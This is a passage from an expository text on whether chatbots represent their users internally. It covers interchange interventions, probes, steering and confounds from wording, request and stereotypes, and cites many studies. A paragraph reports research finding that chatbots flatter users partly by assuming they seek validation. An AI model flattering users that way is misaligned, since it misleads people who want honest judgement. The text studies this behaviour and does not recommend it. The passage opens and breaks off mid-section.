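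Interchanging both registers together raises IIA to 100% for all four combinations, because the network then has only the source's information about the user. Treating the registers as a single variable requires what Geiger and colleagues call a variable merge, which combines R1 and R2, and a value merge, which counts both "adult in R1, R2 empty" and "R1 empty, adult in R2" as "adult", and does the same for "child". Whether the result should count as one variable depends on how researchers choose high-level variables.

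The merged variable works partly because the network has only one output. Suppose the network has a second output, whether to suggest asking a parent, and for this it uses R2 if R2 holds a value, uses R1 if only R1 does, and treats the user as an adult if both are empty. In conversations with only one kind of cue, vocabulary and advice always agree, and interchanging both registers still gives an IIA of 100%.

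The difference appears when a user writes "I'm forty" in a child's slang. R1 holds "adult" and R2 holds "child", so the network explains mortgages in an adult's vocabulary and then suggests asking a parent. No single value of U fits both outputs, because "adult" gets the advice wrong and "child" gets the vocabulary wrong. This failure is easy to miss in an average. If 1% of the sources contain conflicting cues like these, and a success requires both outputs to be right, IIA is still 99%. Researchers have to write such conversations deliberately and report the results separately.

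Like total cholesterol, a user variable can be too coarse to screen off its causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) notes that when a variable with many values screens off a correlation, a variable that sorts those values into only two groups generally doesn't. A chatbot might estimate age in years and explain things more simply to a seven-year-old than to a fifteen-year-old. If researchers count both as "child", the stated age will still affect the answer after they fix U.

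The two requirements help to distinguish a user variable U that has too few values from a bypass. If U has too few values but the site holds the full estimate and the cues have no other route, the base requirement holds. The source requirement fails because two "child" sources can give different answers. Researchers could then try a variable with more values. A bypass breaks the base requirement, and adding values to U doesn't fix that.

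### Routes round a site in a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, which move information between tokens through attention. At each layer, attention takes a weighted mix of information from a token and those before it, and adds the mix to that token's residual stream. Information from user cues can therefore reach the answer by many routes.

Suppose that, in the conversation where an adult mentions a wife and asks how a mortgage works, an interchange sets the user variable to "child" at the last token of the message, halfway through the layers. In the remaining layers, that token can attend to the unedited activations at "My wife and I" and pick up evidence that the user is an adult. When the chatbot writes its answer, each new token starts at the first layer and can attend to every token of the message, so information about the wife can reach the answer without passing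 through the edited activations. Some of that information may also remain at the last token, in directions outside the subspace that researchers replaced.

The answer creates a further route, because every word the chatbot writes becomes part of the conversation text. If an answer opens with "Imagine you're saving up for a really big toy", the network computes the rest from text that now contains new evidence that the user is a child. An edit that influenced only the opening could therefore produce a whole answer for a child. Within one answer, this doesn't violate screening off, since the opening is part of Y and U helped to determine it. But in a longer conversation, earlier answers belong to the base, so an explanation written for a child three turns ago is also a cue. To limit this effect, researchers can supply the same neutral opening in every run and measure only the words immediately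 after it.

*Single-Position Intervention Fails*, by Cheng and Zhang (2026), contains a close analogue, though it studies tasks that a model picks up from examples, not users. Each prompt contained five worked examples, such as "cat" becoming "CAT", followed by a new word. Cheng and Zhang used eight tasks and worked mainly with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model with 28 layers. A simple probe at the last token of the examples identified the task with 100% accuracy. But when they replaced the activations there with the average from prompts for another task, the model never switched to that task, whichever layer they edited. Editing the first token of the new question also failed.

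Replacing activations at many positions at once worked better. For one pair of tasks, replacing the activations of all the example tokens at layer 8 made the model switch tasks in 96% of 50 trials. Replacing only those of the answer tokens gave 94%, and replacing only those of the question tokens gave 0%. Setting the activation at the last example token to zero at layer 14 didn't reduce accuracy on the original task. The examples were redundant, so the model could do without the information at that token.

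User cues scattered over a conversation could behave the same way. A probe might decode "child" perfectly at one token, but an interchange there might still fail because later tokens get the same information from other positions. A failure at a single position is therefore weak evidence against a user variable.

The positive half of the result is less secure. Replacing the activations at the answer tokens of every example changed the task only 16.7% of the time on average across all 56 ordered pairs of tasks, and 40 pairs stayed below 10%, so for most pairs the experiment doesn't show where the model represents the task. Most of the tests used only ten inputs per pair. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the edit transfers a template for the output's format, because adding a full stop to the capitalised word reduced transfer to 0%. They also inserted activations averaged over ten prompts rather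 than taken from a single run, so the edited states may not resemble any that a real prompt produces.

Enlarging the site closes some of these routes, but a site that is too large also carries over the source conversation's request. If researchers replace all the activations at every token of the message, they have in effect run the source conversation. The site has to cover every place from which user information reaches the answer without replacing the request.

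### One persona, six kinds of cue

The largest comparison of cues so far uses only behaviour. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) describe users to language models in six different ways. They tested ten personas, each of which specified a single attribute: one of three genders, four racial or ethnic groups or three age ranges. The cue was one of the following:

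- a name in the user's message
- a name in the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions to the model
- an explicit statement of the attribute in the user's message
- an explicit statement in the system prompt
- an earlier conversation by a real person with the attribute
- an earlier conversation that a language model had generated for such a person

Each cue came in five versions per persona. The researchers combined them with 1,666 questions and gave them to seven models: two each from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, and GPT-4o mini. Five hundred of the questions asked for medical, legal, political or salary advice, or were about government benefits. Another 500 asked whether a medical claim was true, 500 asked whether the writer of a forum post was in the wrong, and 166 asked the model to write about a political issue. The researchers collected three answers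 to each prompt, about 10.5 million in total.

Weeber and colleagues tested the null hypothesis that all cues for the same persona give the same result, which implies a correlation of 1 between the results for any two kinds of cue. Screening off predicts nearly the same thing if every cue sets U to the same value. Overall, they found correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between kinds of cue, all significantly different from 1. The correlations were above 0.98 for salary advice but only 0.73 to 0.90 for medical claims. The choice of model mattered more than the kind of cue, with correlations between models of 0.68 to 0.88.

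These correlations are poor evidence either for or against a user variable. They are calculated across questions as well as personas, so a model that gave every user the same answers would score almost 1. Weeber and colleagues read the high correlation for salaries as a sign that the cues had little impact there. The models' answers also varied at random, which alone pulls a correlation below 1, so a correlation of exactly 1 can be rejected even without a large difference between cues.

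The questions form eight tasks, which with three attributes gives 24 combinations. The models treated personas significantly differently in 20 of these when users stated the attribute in their own message, in 9 when the cue was a real person's earlier conversation, and in 1 when it was a name in the system prompt. The effect of age varied particularly widely between these cues. Users who stated an age of 55 or over received salary recommendations about $7,800 higher than users who stated an age of 18 to 34, and the models told them to seek medical attention 13 percentage points more often. Neither difference was significant when the cue was a real person's earlier conversation.

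In one case, the difference between White and Black users reversed. On the forum posts, models agreed with the forum's verdict 4.0 percentage points more often for users who said they were White than for users who said they were Black. With earlier conversations by real people, they agreed 1.2 points less often for White users than for Black users. Both differences were statistically significant.

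Weeber and colleagues conclude that models don't appear to connect names and conversation histories to their internal representations of explicitly stated attributes. If so, these models would resemble the network with two registers. But they measured only the models' outputs, and a network with a single user variable could produce the same pattern.

### Measuring the user variable inside the network

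The alternative explanation is that different cues lead the model to infer different values of U. A first name is much weaker evidence of age than a stated age. Suppose U is the probability that the user is over 55, and the recommended salary rises in proportion to it. If stating an age moves that probability from 0 to 1 and adds $7,800, a name that moves it by 5 percentage points adds about $390. The smallest significant salary difference between age groups in the study was $666, so a $390 effect could easily go unnoticed. Small or absent effects of names are therefore compatible with U carrying all their influence.

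Weak evidence doesn't explain the reversal on the forum posts so easily. If a stated race and a conversation history moved the same estimate in the same direction by different amounts, the difference in the answers should keep its sign. But the histories may have changed other things as well. Weeber and colleagues used only five histories per persona and didn't control their content, except to leave out explicit mentions of the attributes. Using those five with hundreds of questions gives a more precise average for them but doesn't show that other histories would have the same effect. The histories may also differ in class, political views or topic, and some of those differences change the request. An explicit statement can change the request too. Weeber and colleagues suggest that the model may treat it as a sign that the user wants a tailored answer.

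To separate these explanations, researchers have to measure U inside the network. They could take the same salary question from two users, one who says they are 60 and one whose name is typical of that age, and swap the activations at the proposed site. If this also swaps the recommendations, the two cues had produced different values at the site. If the recommendations don't change, the difference reaches the answer by another route. Researchers could run this experiment on six of the seven models, whose weights are publicly available.

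Researchers have to use the same measurement to decide which sources count as equivalent. The source requirement applies only to conversations with the same value of U, and sorting them by persona assumes that every cue conveyed the attribute. Researchers can't sort them by the answers either, because they could then attribute any difference between two answers to a difference in U, and no result would count against the user variable. They therefore have to fit the map from activations to user values on one set of topics, then use it unchanged to classify conversations about other topics before they look at the answers.

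## Telling the user variable apart from wording and request

A site can pass an interchange test and still hold something other than the user variable. It may hold traces of the words that revealed the user, such as "I'm eight", or part of the request, such as the topic of school. To rule these out, researchers have to change the words while keeping the user the same, and separately change what the user asks about.

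### Probes trained on role-played users

Few real conversations come with reliable facts about the user, so Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used artificial conversations. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat role-played users with a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, and generated between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations for each attribute. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict the attribute from Llama-2-Chat-13B's activations on these conversations.

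A reading probe uses activations recorded after adding an unfinished sentence to the conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is". A control probe uses activations recorded at the end of the user's message, without asking anything about the user. Control probes are better suited to testing for a user variable, because the sentence added for a reading probe may itself cause the network to estimate the user's age.

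To steer the chatbot, the researchers multiplied a control probe's weights for one class, such as "older adult", by a chosen factor and added the result to the activations in some layers. The answers changed accordingly, as in the Hawaii flights example from Viégas and Wattenberg's lecture. They also found that the chatbot gave longer and more detailed answers when it modeled the user as a man.

### What the wording alone can predict

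The probes were very accurate, but the role-players had written their messages to reveal the attribute. Garg therefore trained classifiers on the same conversations without using a language model at all. They received only counts of single words, pairs of words and strings of two to four characters, with more weight on the rarer ones. The table gives the share of conversations that each method classified correctly:

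| Attribute | Chance | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe scored within the margin of error of the wording classifier, and every control probe scored below it. The classifiers did about as well (0.91 to 0.98) when Garg removed the chatbot's replies, so the cues were in what the role-played users wrote.

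Garg concludes that the probe accuracies do not establish whether the chatbot has a user model.

Some of what the classifiers learned may not be about users. When Garg trained them on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested them on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. Garg attributes part of the drop to the writing style of the model that generated the conversations. Style doesn't explain the gender result well, because a classifier both trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations reached only 0.77. Those conversations may contain fewer cues to gender.

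*What gives you away*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replicates the probes and measures the effect of single phrases. In the post, the gender probe assigned a neutral message a 0.94 probability of coming from a man. Adding "Dad of three" raised this to 0.996, and adding "mum of three" lowered it to 0.50. The neutral message had log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "man" to the probability of "woman") of 2.75, and the two phrases each shifted this by 2.75 in opposite directions.

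A classifier that counts words works in just this way, by adding a fixed amount for each phrase. But so does a rational estimate of the user's gender. By Bayes' rule, an independent piece of evidence changes the log-odds by a fixed amount:

```
log-odds after phrase = log-odds before + log( P(phrase | man) / P(phrase | woman) )
```

The regular effect of the phrases is therefore compatible with both explanations.

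According to Garg, testing for a user model would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute. Taken literally, this would leave the chatbot nothing to infer the attribute from. A practical alternative is to test a probe or DAS rotation on kinds of cue absent from its training data. Garg cites an example from research on whether models represent truth. Classifiers trained on the wording of statements comparing numbers did no better than chance at judging translations from Spanish (0.49), while probes trained on the same statements scored 0.97.

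### What steering and mediation add

The wording classifiers predict the attribute as well as the probes do, but they don't test how the network uses the information. Steering tests this, even when the attribute is easy to predict from the text alone.

In their follow-up study, Chen and colleagues used probes to measure how the user's attributes in the text affected the internal representations of several open-weight chatbots. They also removed individual words from the message to see how much each one changed the probe's prediction. They then measured how the representation affected the answer by shifting the activations along the probe's direction while the chatbot answered 120 requests.

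Chen and colleagues report that these edits had the same effects on the answers as stating the user's attribute in the conversation. As they gradually raised the socioeconomic status in the representation, the chatbot suggested increasingly expensive items. Probes trained on the artificial conversations also predicted the self-reported gender of real Reddit users from their comments with 89.5% accuracy. This is a harder test than predicting gender in new conversations by the same role-players. But men and women may discuss different subjects on Reddit, so this result also needs a comparison with the wording.

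This is better evidence than steering alone, because the comparison with a stated attribute provides a standard for what the edited answer should look like. But the two effects together don't fully test mediation. The cues may still affect the answer without going through the representation, and the researchers chose the size of the edit instead of using the value that the cue produced.

A causal effect doesn't show that a direction is specific to the user. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) gives an example with another variable, authority, in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers copied activations between high-authority and low-authority prompts, using one to four directions at each of eight layers. They fitted the directions on facts about the colours of 36 subjects and tested them on 24 new ones. Using more directions reproduced more of authority's effect on the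 new subjects. But the additional directions failed a control that fitted them with shuffled authority labels, so the improvement wasn't evidence that they represented authority.

The same control would work for users. Researchers could assign the labels "child" and "adult" to conversations at random, fit a subspace to those labels and repeat the interchange. If the answers change about as much as they do with the correct labels, the subspace affects the answers for some reason other than the user's age.

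Chen and colleagues say that confounding variables make it hard to measure how chatbots treat users. In the role-played conversations, the user's attribute and the topic often occur together, so a probe's direction may mix the two. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) point out in *Reading Between the Prompts* that the role-playing models conveyed the attributes mostly through stereotypes, so the effect of stereotypes can't be isolated in those data.

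### When a statement and a stereotype conflict

Neplenbroek and colleagues wrote the user's messages from templates. In each conversation, the user introduced themselves and then asked for advice or recommendations in six messages. The introduction stated an age, gender, race or socioeconomic status, or gave no such information. The six messages mentioned food, drinks, hobbies or character traits that were neutral or stereotypical of some group. One template was "I am really into {}. Do you have any recommendations?"

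This gave 14,000 conversations, which the researchers ran on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They trained probes only on the introductions, with "no information" as one of the classes, and then tested the probes later in the conversation. A word-counting classifier trained on "I am a woman" would have learned nothing about clothing design, so this is close to the test that the role-played conversations couldn't provide.

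When users gave no demographic information, stereotypical content changed the probes' predictions considerably. For Gemma, the probe predicted "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian content, compared with 7.4% of neutral ones. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and 0%. The models' answers sometimes changed too. After one such conversation, the user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from their own culture, and Llama described Korean street food and K-pop.

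In other conversations, the user states one identity and then mentions things stereotypical of another. These cues conflict, as when someone writes "I'm forty" in a child's slang, so a model that uses a single user variable can again answer differently from one that uses the cues separately. These conversations also test whether the probe detects only the words of the introduction. If so, it should keep predicting the stated group, because those words are still in the conversation.

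Gemma's probe often predicted a stereotyped identity instead of the one the user had stated. When users said they were white but mentioned things stereotypical of another race, for example, the probe predicted that other race more often. Across the most strongly affected groups, it predicted the stereotyped group in 56.4% to 74.2% of cases and the stated one in 23.9% to 39.3%. Llama was more stable, but its probe still predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. So inferences from stereotypes can persist after the user has stated a different identity.

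The results are consistent with either a single variable or separate cues. When users asked Gemma directly what their gender was, it rarely named the stereotyped one. But when they asked for something that depended on their gender, its mentions of the stereotyped gender increased by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points. Different cues could control different answers. Or Gemma could have learned to avoid direct questions about demographics, since many of its answers named no group.

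The internal measurements also have a weakness. Neplenbroek and colleagues added the unfinished sentence "I think the gender of this user is" and averaged the probes' accuracy over the last five layers, where the network is close to producing its next word. The probes may therefore have detected the word the network was about to predict. The other internal measure, surprisal, is the negative logarithm of that word's probability, so the two measures may not be independent evidence of a stored user variable.

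Steering provides some support for this concern. When the researchers steered the chatbots back towards the stated identity, that identity became the most probable group in more than 77% of conversations. But as they increased the steering strength, the answers mentioned the group more often, until they consisted only of its name. The direction apparently promotes the word for the group as well as, or instead of, the belief that the user belongs to it. Steering towards "no information" made many answers mention the stereotyped group even more often, which was the opposite of the intended effect.

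The added sentence can cause other problems. In neutral conversations, the probes for Llama and Gemma tended to predict that the user was a child. *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it*, another LessWrong post, describes a similar bias toward "child", whatever the user's actual group. A commenter suspected that information from the added sentence and the topic was leaking into the probe.

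In these conversations, the stereotyped hobby is also the topic of the request. For example, a man says that he is really into clothing design and asks for recommendations. Researchers could separate the two by having him write, "My sister is really into clothing design. Do you have any recommendations for her?" This keeps the topic but makes the hobby his sister's. If the probe's estimate of his gender changes just as much as when the hobby is his, the probe is responding to the topic.

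### Swapping the user and the request separately

An interchange can test this separation directly if researchers have proposed one site for the user and another for the request. Suppose the base is the adult's question about mortgages and the source is the child's question about volcanoes. Swapping neither site, one site or both gives four cases:

| | Keep the request | Swap the request |
|---|---|---|
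| **Keep the user** | Mortgages, explained to an adult | Volcanoes, explained to an adult |
| **Swap the user** | Mortgages, explained to a child | Volcanoes, explained to a child |

The top-left case has no edit, so it only checks that the high-level model predicts ordinary answers. The bottom-right case swaps both sites, so it would succeed even if the two together carried the entire source conversation with the user and request mixed. Only the cases in which researchers swap one site and keep the other can show that the user and the request are represented separately.

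Researchers should classify each answer twice, once by its audience and once by its topic. Swapping the user can carry over part of the request as well. For example, the chatbot may still explain mortgages but compare rising debt to lava. If swapping the request makes the chatbot explain things as if to a child, the request site may contain information about the user.

The test can detect leakage from the request only if the source conversation is about a different topic. Suppose that in the original conversation an adult asks about mortgages. If the source is a child who also asks about mortgages, a user site that carries the whole request will pass, because the swap replaces the request with an identical one. Researchers can also use a second adult who asks about volcanoes as the source. Swapping the user site should then change nothing, so if the topic of the answer changes, the site also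 carries information about the request. Because a chatbot's answers vary randomly, researchers can compare this change with the variation between repeated answers to the unedited conversation.

Swapping the request can change the audience without leakage, because the request is also evidence about the user. Children probably ask about volcanoes more often than adults do, for example. If the network uses the request to estimate the user, changing the request early in the computation may also change U. To check this, researchers can swap the request while holding the user site at its value in the unedited base. If the answer is then for an adult, the request was affecting the answer through U. If it is still for a child, the request site carries information about the user, or the request affects the audience by another route.

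Swapping both components is important because researchers' labels for them may be wrong. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) provides an example from text unrelated to users. The researchers divided the activations halfway through Mistral-7B into a "behaviour" component and an "identity" component, and swapped each between the two texts in 25 pairs. They compared the resulting next-word predictions with those for both original texts, using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same.

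Replacing the behaviour component with the one from the second text had almost no effect. The median divergence was only 0.03 from the first text's predictions and 10.4 from the second's. Replacing the identity component brought the predictions close to those for the second text, with median divergences of 5.91 and 0.59. A similar measurement for users could detect leakage too small to change the category of the answer.

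Larger sites can also carry over the chatbot's own words. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on the character a chatbot plays, rather than on its user. The K/V cache stores the information that attention uses from earlier tokens. Replacing the whole cache with one from a run with a different character also brings over the text the chatbot generated in that character, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the character from the effect of the text.

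Another intervention in the same study used the same sequence of words for both characters. Researchers could do something similar for users by inserting the same earlier replies into the child's and the adult's conversations.

### Attributes that depend on the request

The two-by-two design assumes that every kind of user can make every request. This assumption holds reasonably well for age. An eight-year-old can ask about mortgages, even if few do, so researchers can say what the chatbot should answer. Other attributes depend partly on the request, and for some of them it may be unclear what it would mean to change the user while keeping the request the same.

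Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a direction representing the user's expertise in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They took the average activations for sentences claiming years of study and subtracted the average for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, steering towards expertise made the answers harder to read, and steering away from it made them easier.

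Fuentes and Mueller then added a profession to questions from 20 occupations. In nearly all of them, the expertise score was higher when the user's profession matched the subject of the question. The score therefore reflects how the user's background relates to the request, not only who the user is. They also note that the question itself can affect the score, since a model might treat questions about software as more expert than questions about design.

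This relation can be written as E = e(P, C), where P is the user's profession, C is the request and E is the user's expertise in the subject of the request. P is a property of the user and can stay the same when the request changes, but E generally changes with the request. An interchange could show which of the two a site holds. Suppose the source is a nurse asking about drug doses, and the base is a beginner in programming asking how to reverse a linked list. If the site holds the profession, the chatbot should explain linked lists as it would to a nurse, probably in simple terms. If it holds the expertise already computed for the source, the answer should become more technical.

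Another experiment by Fuentes and Mueller gives a reason to check whose expertise the direction represents. They gave the models 111 résumés for an IT job and asked whether to hire each candidate. Steering away from expertise lowered Llama-3-8B's hiring rate from 95.3% to 41.2%, and steering towards it raised Gemma-2-2B's rate from 49.6% to 74.6%. Fuentes and Mueller used the task to test how general the direction was, but the candidate is not the user. If the direction represents the competence of both, changing it can alter how the model represents a person in the request, which changing a user variable should not do.

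Intent is harder to separate from wording and request. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs’ assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, study questions such as "am I in the wrong?" They suggest that chatbots flatter users partly because chatbots underestimate how often people want information rather than reassurance. The most common two-word phrase in the assumptions they elicited from models on such questions was "seeking validation". They also report evidence that the assumptions have a causal role.

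Wanting reassurance describes both the user and what the user is asking for. If researchers change the intent from "wants an honest judgement" to "wants reassurance", they change the request even though the words stay the same, so there is no further fact about whether the interchange changed U or C. Researchers can include the kind of answer wanted in C and test only the user's other attributes, or they can treat intent as a joint property of the user and the request. A successful swap of intent would not show in either case that the network represents the user separately from the request.

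Some intentions are easier to separate from the request. A person who asks how to open a lock may be locked out of their own house or planning a burglary. The requested instructions are the same in both cases, so researchers can keep the request fixed and change its purpose. The predicted answers also differ, since the chatbot might help the person who is locked out and refuse the burglar. The two-by-two design applies to this kind of intent as long as C contains the requested instructions and not the reason for wanting them.

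## How the high-level variables are chosen

Researchers must propose the high-level model that causal abstraction tests. Given a variable with the values "child" and "adult", DAS can search for a subspace that plays its role. But if the network instead distinguishes fluent readers from struggling ones, and most children fall into the second group, DAS can't reveal that. A high IIA therefore supports a user variable only over alternatives that predict different results on the same input pairs.

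Before running anything, researchers have to make at least five choices:

- Which attributes of the user to include. Holmov and colleagues fixed a list of 13 in advance, and some of them overlap.
- How many values each attribute has. Age could be "child" or "adult", one of five bands, or a number of years.
- Whether a value is a category or a probability, such as a 70% chance that the user is a child.
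- Whether to use one variable or several. Two ages, two genders and three levels of expertise could be one variable with 12 values, or three variables that researchers should be able to change one at a time.
- How to group the outputs. Exact wordings are too fine, but categories can also be too coarse. If the only ones are "answers" and "refuses", a mortgage question gives no informative pairs, because the chatbot answers everyone.

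Philosophers of causation have studied the same problem in other sciences. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, asks whether to treat intelligence as one variable or as several abilities, and notes that the choice will probably affect which causes researchers find. He argues that once the aim is causal explanation, facts about the system determine which variables serve it, so the choice isn't arbitrary. Three of his criteria matter here: interventions on a variable should be well defined, researchers should be able to set each variable independently of the others, and the relations between variables should be stable.

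### Ambiguous manipulations

An intervention is poorly defined if researchers can carry it out in several ways that have different effects. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call a manipulation ambiguous when the value of the manipulated variable leaves open the values of the underlying causes. They illustrate this with invented figures for total cholesterol, where HDL protects the heart and LDL harms it:

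| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Given their figures for how common each combination is, the risk in the whole population is 0.48, so setting total cholesterol to "medium" can lower the risk to 0.1 or raise it to 0.8. A randomised trial would produce one result, depending on the diet or drug it used. It would not show that another way of reaching the same total could have the opposite effect.

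Spirtes and Scheines then change the figures so that the risk of heart disease is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 for low, medium or high total cholesterol, whatever its composition. This makes the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease determinate. But HDL also affects a second disease, which occurs in 20% of people with low HDL and 90% of people with high HDL, and the effect of total cholesterol on that disease still depends on which component changes. *But Where Do the Variables of My Causal Model Come From?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, also notes that total cholesterol might be a good variable for studying some diseases and a bad one for others. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* requires interventions on X to be well defined with respect to the particular effect Y.

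Researchers edit a neural network's activations by copying in a specific list of numbers, so they know exactly what they changed. Describing the edit as "setting U to child" is ambiguous, because many different activations translate to "child". Suppose a chatbot recommends films meant for teenagers in 5% of its answers to seven-year-olds and 65% of its answers to twelve-year-olds. Setting U to "child" then has no single effect on film choice. If the chatbot tells both groups to ask a parent before taking medicine, the same edit does have a single effect on safety advice.

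Averaging can hide the problem. With equal numbers of sources of each age, "child" would appear to lead to a teenage film 35% of the time, which is wrong for both groups. Checking the source requirement would reveal the difference. Avoiding interventions wouldn't help, because ill-defined variables can also mislead standard methods of inferring causes from data (Casini et al., 2021).

### Independence and stability

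Separate variables in a high-level causal model must be ones that can be set independently. Total cholesterol, HDL and LDL can't all be separate variables, because fixing any two fixes the third. "Age in years" and "child or adult" can't both be variables either, because the first determines the second. Age and profession can be separate variables. No eight-year-old is a surgeon, but a user can claim to be one, and researchers can set "child" at one site in the language model and "surgeon" at another. The high-level model has to predict the language model's answer for that combination. If researchers can't change one variable without changing the other, they should consider merging the two or adding an arrow from age to profession.

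Stability matters because the function g is otherwise almost unrestricted. With two kinds of user and 50 requests, g is a table of 100 entries, and the interchange equality doesn't require them to follow any pattern. "Child" could mean shorter sentences in answers about mortgages and longer ones in answers about volcanoes. Such a table doesn't cover a fifty-first request, so only a more general relation, such as "children get shorter sentences, whatever the topic", can be tested on one. Woodward notes that there is more reason to suspect overfitting (fitting accidents of the data) when a relation holds only in a narrow range of circumstances.

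### Proportionality

A variable can also be too specific or too general for its effect. *Proportionality* (2021) recounts the philosopher Stephen Yablo's 1992 example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red targets and no others. Sophie pecks at a scarlet target. Yablo argues that the target's being red, not its being scarlet, caused her to peck, because any other shade of red would have had the same result.

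In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo states the principle using a counterfactual, rather than probabilistic, notion of screening off. One possible cause, x, screens off another, y, if the effect would still have occurred had x occurred without y. For example, red screens off scarlet if the effect would still have occurred with another shade of red. A proportional cause screens off every more specific version of itself and is not screened off by any more general version.

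Suppose a chatbot simplifies its vocabulary for everyone it represents as under thirteen. "The user is eight" is too specific, and "the user is under eighteen" is too general because a sixteen-year-old would get the ordinary vocabulary. Researchers can find the boundary by using source inputs from users of each age. But if the chatbot also simplifies its vocabulary for adults who are learning English, "under thirteen" is too specific as well. The proportional cause would be something the two groups share, such as a basic reading level, and "age" would be the wrong name for the variable.

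Proportionality alone can lead to empty explanations. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that Woodward's approach can favour explanations so high-level that they are almost empty. For the chatbot, a variable could have two values, "whatever leads to a simple answer" and "whatever doesn't". This variable would be perfectly proportional to the vocabulary but would explain nothing about users.

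### A plan for the answer

A less artificial variable raises the same difficulty. Before it produces the first word, a network might compute a plan for the answer, such as "write simply". Like the user variable, this plan, W, is a quantity in the activations on which the answer depends. The rival high-level model uses W in place of U:

```
W = w(text)   C = h(text)   Y = k(W, C)
```

Suppose that in every test conversation W is "write simply" when U is "child" and "write normally" when U is "adult". For the adult's mortgage question and the child's volcano question, both models predict that the interchange produces a simple explanation of mortgages. Their predictions also match for every other pair, so they have exactly the same IIA. More pairs of the same kind can't distinguish the two models. The screening-off condition can't either, because if all the cues affect vocabulary through W,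 the plan meets both the source and the base requirement.

The network might compute the plan from an estimate of the user:

```
text -> U -> W -> Y
```

Here W screens off U from the vocabulary, but U is still a cause. Yablo argues, adapting an argument from Bertrand Russell, that if later events could disqualify a cause by screening it off, no cause could come before its effect. In another network, a stated age, a childish misspelling and a mention of a teacher might each set W to "write simply" without the network estimating the user's age. Researchers who found the site of W in that network would wrongly report a user variable.

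One remedy is to use conversations in which the plan doesn't match the user's age. For example, an adult might write, "Please explain it in very short words." If an interchange from this source simplifies the mortgage answer, the site holds the plan or the user's instruction, not the user's age. This test can rule out the simplest version of the rival model, but the network could have one site for simplification that the user requests and another for simplification that childish cues trigger. The second site would also pass this test, because the adult's message contains no childish cues. As long as vocabulary is the only output, researchers can always redefine the plan as "whatever age-related cues do to the vocabulary", and the two models will again make the same predictions.

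### Unlike outputs

To separate the two explanations, researchers need several outputs that depend on age for different reasons. They could ask for an explanation of mortgages, a film recommendation and advice on a headache. With an adult's conversation as the base and a child's as the source, the predictions depend on what the site holds:

| Site holds | Explanation of mortgages | Film | Headache |
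|---|---|---|---|
| The user's age | Child's vocabulary | A family film | Tell a parent |
| "Write simply" | Child's vocabulary | A film for adults, described simply | Adult advice in simple words |
| "Be cautious" | Adult's vocabulary | A family film | Perhaps see a doctor |

The third row shows why the outputs must be unlike one another. Film choice and safety advice could both change because the network has become more cautious. Changes in both reading level and film choice are harder to explain by a single plan, since using short sentences doesn't make a violent film unsuitable.

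Researchers should fit the site using one output and then test it, unchanged, on the others. If they train the rotation on all three outputs at once, a subspace of several dimensions might hold three separate plans. They should also report IIA for each output. A site that holds only "write simply" would score 100% on reading level and could score 0% on the other two outputs. The average over equal numbers of informative pairs would then be 33%, which could be mistaken for the score of an imprecise user variable.

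Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, use similar reasoning to work out what a personalised assistant has stored about someone. In one example, the assistant suggests vegetarian restaurants although the request didn't mention diet. Repeating the request shows whether the choice persists, but the restaurant context could explain both answers. They therefore switch to arranging catering, again leaving the diet open. Choosing meat would count against a stored vegetarian diet, unless the new request asked for meat. A film request used to test for a user variable must likewise leave the audience open. "Recommend a film for my six-year-old" is unsuitable because it fixes the audience whatever the value of U.

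A more elaborate plan, "write simply, choose family films and refer the user to a parent", could still fit all three outputs. If one small site controlled all three, its effects would be close to those of a user variable. Researchers could then ask the model a question whose answer is a fact about the user, such as "Am I old enough to vote?" If an interchange at the same site changes the answer from "yes" to "no", the site holds more than instructions about how to treat the user.

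The position of the site also helps distinguish a user variable from a plan for the response. In a transformer, the activations at a token can't depend on later tokens. If a user introduces herself in one message and makes her request in the next, a site in the introduction can't hold a plan specific to that request. It could still hold a general rule such as "write simply from now on", so researchers would also need to test that site on different kinds of output.

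### One quantity and many responses

Adding outputs helps only if researchers limit how each one may depend on the variable. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, explain why. They asked whether a single number, z, between 0 and 1, could account for a model's responses to many questions about the same uncertain fact. If the response to each question can be any function of z, a single real number can encode arbitrary behaviour. They therefore required each yes-or-no response to become steadily more likely as z rises:

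```
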